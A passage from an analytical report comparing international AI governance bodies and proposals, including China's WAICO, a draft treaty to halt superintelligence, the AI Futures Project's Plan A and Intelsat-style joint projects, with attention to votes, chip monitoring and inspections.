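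In practice, China will have other sources of influence. It wrote the original proposal, hosts the headquarters and is by far the most advanced AI power among the members. Chinese officials could easily meet Secretariat staff in Shanghai, much as American officials meet IMF staff in Washington. If most of the technical experts also came from Chinese companies, a small member might struggle to tell whether a proposed standard was the best available or the one Chinese products already met.

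#### How supporters and critics see it

Supporters present WAICO as a way to give poorer countries a say. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) emphasises better representation for the Global South and China's offer of 5,000 training places. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Aicentral cites an academic comparison of WAICO with 15 existing AI governance bodies, in which none of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put development at the centre of its work.

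China has promised the training places to developing countries in general, over five years. Even if only the other 37 founding members received them, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry hire its first AI specialists, but it would not make the country much less dependent on foreign models.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China is trying to win over the Global South and use its support to set the rules for AI. It describes all 29 of WAICO's original signatories as members of the Global South, although the label fits Russia and Serbia poorly. It also cites a Chinese official who said privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly.

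European critics worry that countries lend China legitimacy by joining WAICO. One contributor to a discussion published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe but considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. Another doubts that WAICO is best understood as a norm-setting body. If its main effect is to spread Chinese models and training, most of its influence would come from outside the rules it adopts.

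### Balancing power or forming camps

WAICO and the testing network look like opposing camps. China belongs to WAICO, while the United States and several of its allies belong to the network. Kenya seems to be the only country in both. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group that works on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. India joined it in February 2026, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, and did not sign the Shanghai agreement.

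Trump's and Xi's public positions make a shared body unlikely soon. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran (2026) reported. This nearly rules out American membership of any organisation that might regulate AI. In July Xi had said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". WAICO's stated tasks would not limit what Chinese companies build, so Xi can invite every country to join at little risk.

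A country can, however, belong to both groups. Kenya can test models in Kiswahili with Singapore and Britain, then send officials to China for training. It may get better terms from each side because it can turn to the other. China's downloadable models also strengthen Kenya's position, since Beijing can't switch off a copy running on a Kenyan computer. Access to American models is less secure, as Washington showed in June 2026 when it put export controls on two of Anthropic's.

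A small country loses this advantage once it becomes too dependent on one supplier. Suppose Senegal adopts a WAICO standard for hospital software that only Chinese products meet. It may save money for several years, but if it later wants an American system, it will have to pay to convert its records and retrain its staff. Senegal could reduce this risk by insisting that any standard also work with products from outside the organisation, but with one vote in 38, it would need a lot of support.

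Rival-led bodies balance power between the two leaders better than between leaders and followers. WAICO gives China a forum that Washington cannot dominate, but Senegal, for example, will still depend on Chinese or American technology. The bodies would become real camps if either leader made membership a condition of access to models or chips and required members to leave the rival group. So far, neither group has publicly demanded this.

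Dividing safety work between the groups would also hurt the two leaders, the United States and China. If the testing network found a technique that could defeat the safeguards on many open-weight models, the Chinese developers of the most popular ones would need to know, but no Chinese institute belongs to the network. The members could publish the warning, but that would also alert criminals to the flaw. Washington could instead send it through the incident channel it agreed to set up with Beijing, if that channel covers flaws as well as attacks.

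### The four questions for young institutions

Weaker states have learned some things from these bodies that they could not easily have found out alone. Kenya has evidence about how models behave in Kiswahili, and any government can read the two scientific reports. The bodies have told these states much less about what is happening inside the leading laboratories. WAICO has no record on this yet.

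Members' secrets have stayed safe because members have shared hardly any of them. The institutes' joint test in ten languages used models that anyone could download, and the report draws mainly on published research. Neither case shows whether the institutes could protect a dangerous elicitation technique, or would share one if China were taking part.

The General Assembly followed its rules when it appointed the UN panel over American objections. This supports the case for equal votes, though the United States lost almost nothing by the decision. The network's agreed methods resemble American ones, which either persuasion or power could explain. WAICO's Council has had no disputed votes, so nobody can say whether 13 members would ever vote together against a Chinese proposal.

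The United States voted against the UN panel and faced no visible consequences, but it did not stop the panel from publishing. In WAICO, China is the member to watch. For example, if criminals used a popular Chinese model to attack hospitals in several member states, those states might ask the Secretariat for a public report on the model's safeguards. China could let the staff publish whatever they found, or it could persuade enough governments to handle the matter privately.

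## Proposed AI agreements with a governing body, and the Intelsat precedent

No existing AI body could order a laboratory to stop training a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would create a body with that power. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think that could take decades.

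The AI Futures Project's Plan A also begins with a deal between the United States and China, but would let AI advance under joint supervision. Other researchers want several countries to build advanced AI together through an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. No government has adopted any of these plans, so we can judge their rules but not how rival states would behave under them.

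### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft treaty would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and developers could do smaller ones freely.

Owners would have 120 days to bring any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the banned level, so smaller groups seem fairly safe to leave unmonitored.

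The treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do what takes 432 today, and limits on chips would gradually stop working.

### A council of two

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. It could act only if both governments agreed, and either could veto the staff's decisions.

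Other states could join the Council later, and Scher and colleagues expect these to include powerful states and those with leverage over part of the AI industry. But the treaty has no procedure for admitting them. Since amendments need only the Council's agreement, the United States and China would jointly choose new members, and each could keep out the other's allies. The Council starts small so that it can change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues compare it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board is much larger and has outvoted China and Russia.

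The staff, called the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, check how owners use them and decide which research is too dangerous. In an emergency the director-general could change the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. One government could not easily remove the director-general, because both Council members would have to agree. But either member could block a second term, and if they could not agree on a successor, the post might stay empty, like the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body.

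#### Why both powers keep their own inspectors

The United States and China would each run their own verification effort with their own satellites and spies, so neither would have to rely on the staff. The Coalition Technical Body would also have to give both governments everything it learned. Scher and colleagues think neither country would join without these terms.

American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve in writing every training run between the two limits, wherever it took place. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized language model would have to show its code and data to the staff, then get the consent of one American and one Chinese inspector. The inspectors should not find many new ideas, because they could not take data away and the company could use only methods from an approved list. But they might still learn a lot from seeing the company's data.

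This is almost the opposite of the IAEA's rule against passing a state's secrets to other governments, and it gives up much of the protection that a coordinating body could offer. The two leaders would learn a great deal about everyone while revealing little to third countries.

### One suspected violation

Suppose American satellites spot a large building in western China that uses a lot of electricity and is not on China's list of declared sites. American analysts think it holds 5,000 H100s.

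Washington would notify Beijing, the director-general and the Council. Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If it replied that the building was a weather-forecasting centre, Washington could ask for a challenge inspection, which the Council would have to approve. The treaty does not exclude an accused member from that decision, so China could block an inspection of its own territory. An accused state would have no such veto under the test-ban treaty.

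If Beijing agreed, it would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Foreign officials could watch the building in the meantime and search anyone who left. Both governments would have to approve the inspection team's members, and the team would report only information relevant to the agreement. If the inspectors found 5,000 AI chips, the Council could call for sanctions or demand that China surrender the chips, but either measure would need China's vote.

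A banned training run could finish before even these short deadlines pass. Five thousand H100s would exceed the limit in a little over two days. Exceeding it would not in itself be a disaster, since developers trained models of that size before 2026. A run 100 times larger would take the same chips nearly eight months, which would leave time for an investigation if the two governments wanted one.

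If Beijing refused the inspection, Washington could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take what the treaty calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on the chips. Washington would need credible evidence but not the Council's permission, and would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The members would agree in advance not to retaliate. Neither nuclear power seems likely to keep that promise after the other has bombed its territory. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it could not rule against Washington without Washington's consent.

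The procedure would still have some use even with China's veto. Inspectors would already be working at the declared sites, whistleblowers could seek asylum abroad, and a refusal would make Beijing look guilty. In a serious dispute, however, the two powers would be in much the same position as Washington and Moscow were over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

If the building were in Brazil, the United States and China could order the inspection without Brazil's vote. Brazil could object to individual inspectors but would have to let inspectors in within a day. It could also ask for an inspection of an American data centre, but the United States could refuse.

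### What a third country gives up and gets

Brazil would give up the right to train large models, and its companies would need American and Chinese approval for medium-sized ones. It could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore Brazil's views. In return, Brazil could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and keep using existing models. The Council's members would fund the regular budget, so supervision would cost Brazil little.

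A country that stayed out would normally be unable to buy chips or the machines that make them, and might face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Like the states in Gruber's argument, it might join because the two leaders had made staying out worse. But if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, a country such as Brazil would also gain a lot from stopping the leaders, which it could not do alone.

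The Netherlands has more to bargain with because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Under the treaty, Washington and Beijing would both have to approve each sale of these machines, even to another member. The Dutch government could reasonably ask for a seat on the Council before handing over that decision.

Countries other than the two leaders might prefer to build their own advanced AI models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce models as good as the best. The treaty would close off this option. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to send its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking machines abroad or destroy them. The same rule would apply to the United States, though it is hard to see who would enforce it there.

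### Whether the leader would sign

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up the American lead. They argue that racing is worse, because many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent and nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. A unilateral American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Without global enforcement, a pause by both countries could last longer, perhaps a couple of years, before somebody else caught up.

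An American official who thought the risk was one in 10,000 would have little reason to accept this. However, America's lead would not disappear at once, because American companies could keep running their existing models and the treaty would restrict research into better chips, where China is further behind.

The treaty would also give governments new powers to track researchers and monitor computers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement a handful of people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. They also describe how governments could build up to the treaty in stages, starting with a joint declaration and some information sharing, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The United States and China could try these steps without accepting the argument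 about extinction.

### Plan A: advancing at the same pace

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In their scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's *AI 2040* calls this a recommendation, not a prediction, and supposes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

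The two governments would reach their agreement in 2029. From the early 2030s both would let AI become more capable at the same rate, then pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts. They would use those models to work on safety until the restart in 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by someone who helped write the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would control the factories that make AI chips, and trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' electricity use. They would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could check the other's work. Existing companies would still train the models. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop.

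The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China had two million, it could hide 30,000, nearly 1,900 times as many as the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would still need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The contributor uses this to argue against a halt of many decades, and adds that arms control agreements rarely last that long. A five-year pause may also be too long, since in Gan's illustrative model of breakout, a pause could hold for less than three years even with monitoring at half the assumed price.

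#### Showing a rival everything

Under Plan A, each country would see all of the other's AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this central to the plan, because both sides would use what they saw to decide what to regulate. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that the leading companies would have to publish their algorithms. This would make research much harder to hide, but the country with the better algorithms would give them away.

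The contributor thinks China would agree partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Many American officials would object to such a tie. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that what makes the plan attractive to either government would make the other refuse. He also thinks the plan credits each country with the other's strengths, by assuming that Washington can direct industry as Beijing does and that China can become as open to auditors as the United States.

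Supporters reply that advanced AI would create enough wealth to satisfy both countries, but they recognise that relative gains would still matter. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years, even if they started equal. Plan A would confine the fastest growth to special zones that both countries monitor. That might prevent either country from overwhelming the other, but each zone would need rules, and the countries would have to negotiate them while their economies were changing faster than ever before.

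#### What happens when they disagree

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that each government would also hold switches that could destroy chips the other had acquired after the deal. If the agreement collapsed, neither could use its new chips to win the race.

The switches strongly deter cheating but are a poor way to settle disputes, such as when American auditors think a Chinese model is slightly above the agreed limit and Chinese engineers disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedure between complaining and destroying the other side's investments. The draft treaty handles disputes better because, even with the veto, it gives the two governments deadlines, inspections and smaller penalties to try first.

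Plan A gives other countries little say. The contributor calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. These terms are generous, but the two leaders could change them later. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would let democracies other than the United States vote, because they could outvote it. For the same reason, the United States would probably object to votes for China's partners in WAICO.

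### A joint project, or an IAEA for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work, in a single project. The project would have a monopoly on AGI and prevent the leading country from using it to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it, and members would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. Members' votes would depend on how much they invested, and the United States would hold 52 per cent.

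The United States would therefore win any simple-majority vote on its own. If important decisions needed two-thirds, it would also need the support of partners with about 15 per cent of the votes. The members would share control over the computers and model weights, which might restrain the United States more than the voting rule. But China would not be a founder, and it would see the project as an American alliance trying to build the most powerful technology in the world and forbid it to everyone else.

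Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that an International AI Agency could monitor national rules and make them more alike. A Secure Chips Agreement would support it by restricting the spread of advanced chips. Because an inspectorate need not build anything, this plan would require less of the leaders than a joint project. But the United States already restricts chip exports to China, so Beijing might see the chips agreement as the same policy under an international name.

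The proposals differ most in who would hold the things that rivals want:

| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Developers keep them, but the staff can ask for copies from supervised runs | Existing companies train them and offer them worldwide | The project owns them, and members share control of the weights |
| Chips | Owners keep them at monitored sites | Owners keep them in data centres that the rival audits | Members share control |
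| Findings | The staff give everything to Washington and Beijing | Each leader sees the other's research, and companies publish their algorithms | The project guards them from outsiders |

### What can be learned from Intelsat

Supporters of a joint AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model because the main users of AGI are likely to be businesses, rather than armies or scientists. Countries can own a commercial service together without agreeing on much else.

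A leading country has more reason to admit partners to a satellite network than to an AI project. A call over the network needs a ground station at each end, so every country that joins gives the others a new place to call. A new partner in an AI project may bring money or chip factories, but it also gives spies another place to steal the model from. Stolen model weights are useful immediately, whereas a country can use a satellite for years without learning how to build one. A reader's comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that a multinational project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this could be reason enough to reject such a project.

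#### Whether rules or growth would spread influence

A project that tied votes to investment could shift influence from its largest member to the others, but only if the others invested more and the rules then gave them more votes. Suppose the United States invests $52 billion and its partners $48 billion. If the partners later double their investment to $96 billion, the American share of investment falls to about 35 per cent. The United States would still keep 52 per cent of the votes if the founding agreement fixed them permanently, or if votes could change but the partners never invested more.

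Both the rule and the growth are therefore necessary. The largest member can also delay the change, as the US Congress did with the increase in China's IMF share.

In AI, growth could just as easily concentrate influence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If votes followed computing power, the United States would start with far more than 52 per cent and could gain more by adding computing power faster than its partners. A cap on each member's votes would prevent this. The project could also base votes on how much each country used the project's models, which would favour populous countries over those with many chips.

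*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting companies build AGI while people around the world buy shares in them. Its supporters argue that this would be more practical than an Intelsat-style body and would include more countries. It would spread the profits among those who could afford to invest, but a small shareholder, such as a Kenyan pension fund, could hardly stop a dangerous training run.

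### The four questions for proposed bodies

Weaker states would learn more about the leading states under Plan A than under the draft treaty. Any country whose engineers could understand the algorithms published under Plan A could learn from them, even if it lacked the chips to use them. Under the treaty, staff could share what they knew with other members or the public if this might help prevent extinction, but only the United States and China would be entitled to see everything. A joint project would share information only with its members.

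Neither agreement would do much to stop the leaders from obtaining each other's research. Plan A would still protect the models by making data centres' connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Intelsat's satellites carried other people's messages, so Intelsat is weak evidence of how well partners could guard something as easy to copy as a model.

The draft treaty openly gives the two leading states control, so it would leave less room for informal influence than the IMF does. However, it would not reduce the imbalance between those two states and everyone else. An Intelsat-style project would do more for its smaller members if important decisions needed their votes, although the United States could still pressure them in private.

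Only Plan A gives a leader that dislikes the outcome a strong reason to stay. If the United States walked out, China could destroy much of the computing power that American companies had built under the deal. Washington faced no comparable loss when it left Open Skies or disabled the WTO's appeals system. But a government that planned to leave would first try to disable the switches used to destroy the computing power, so the auditors would have to guard them as carefully as the chips.
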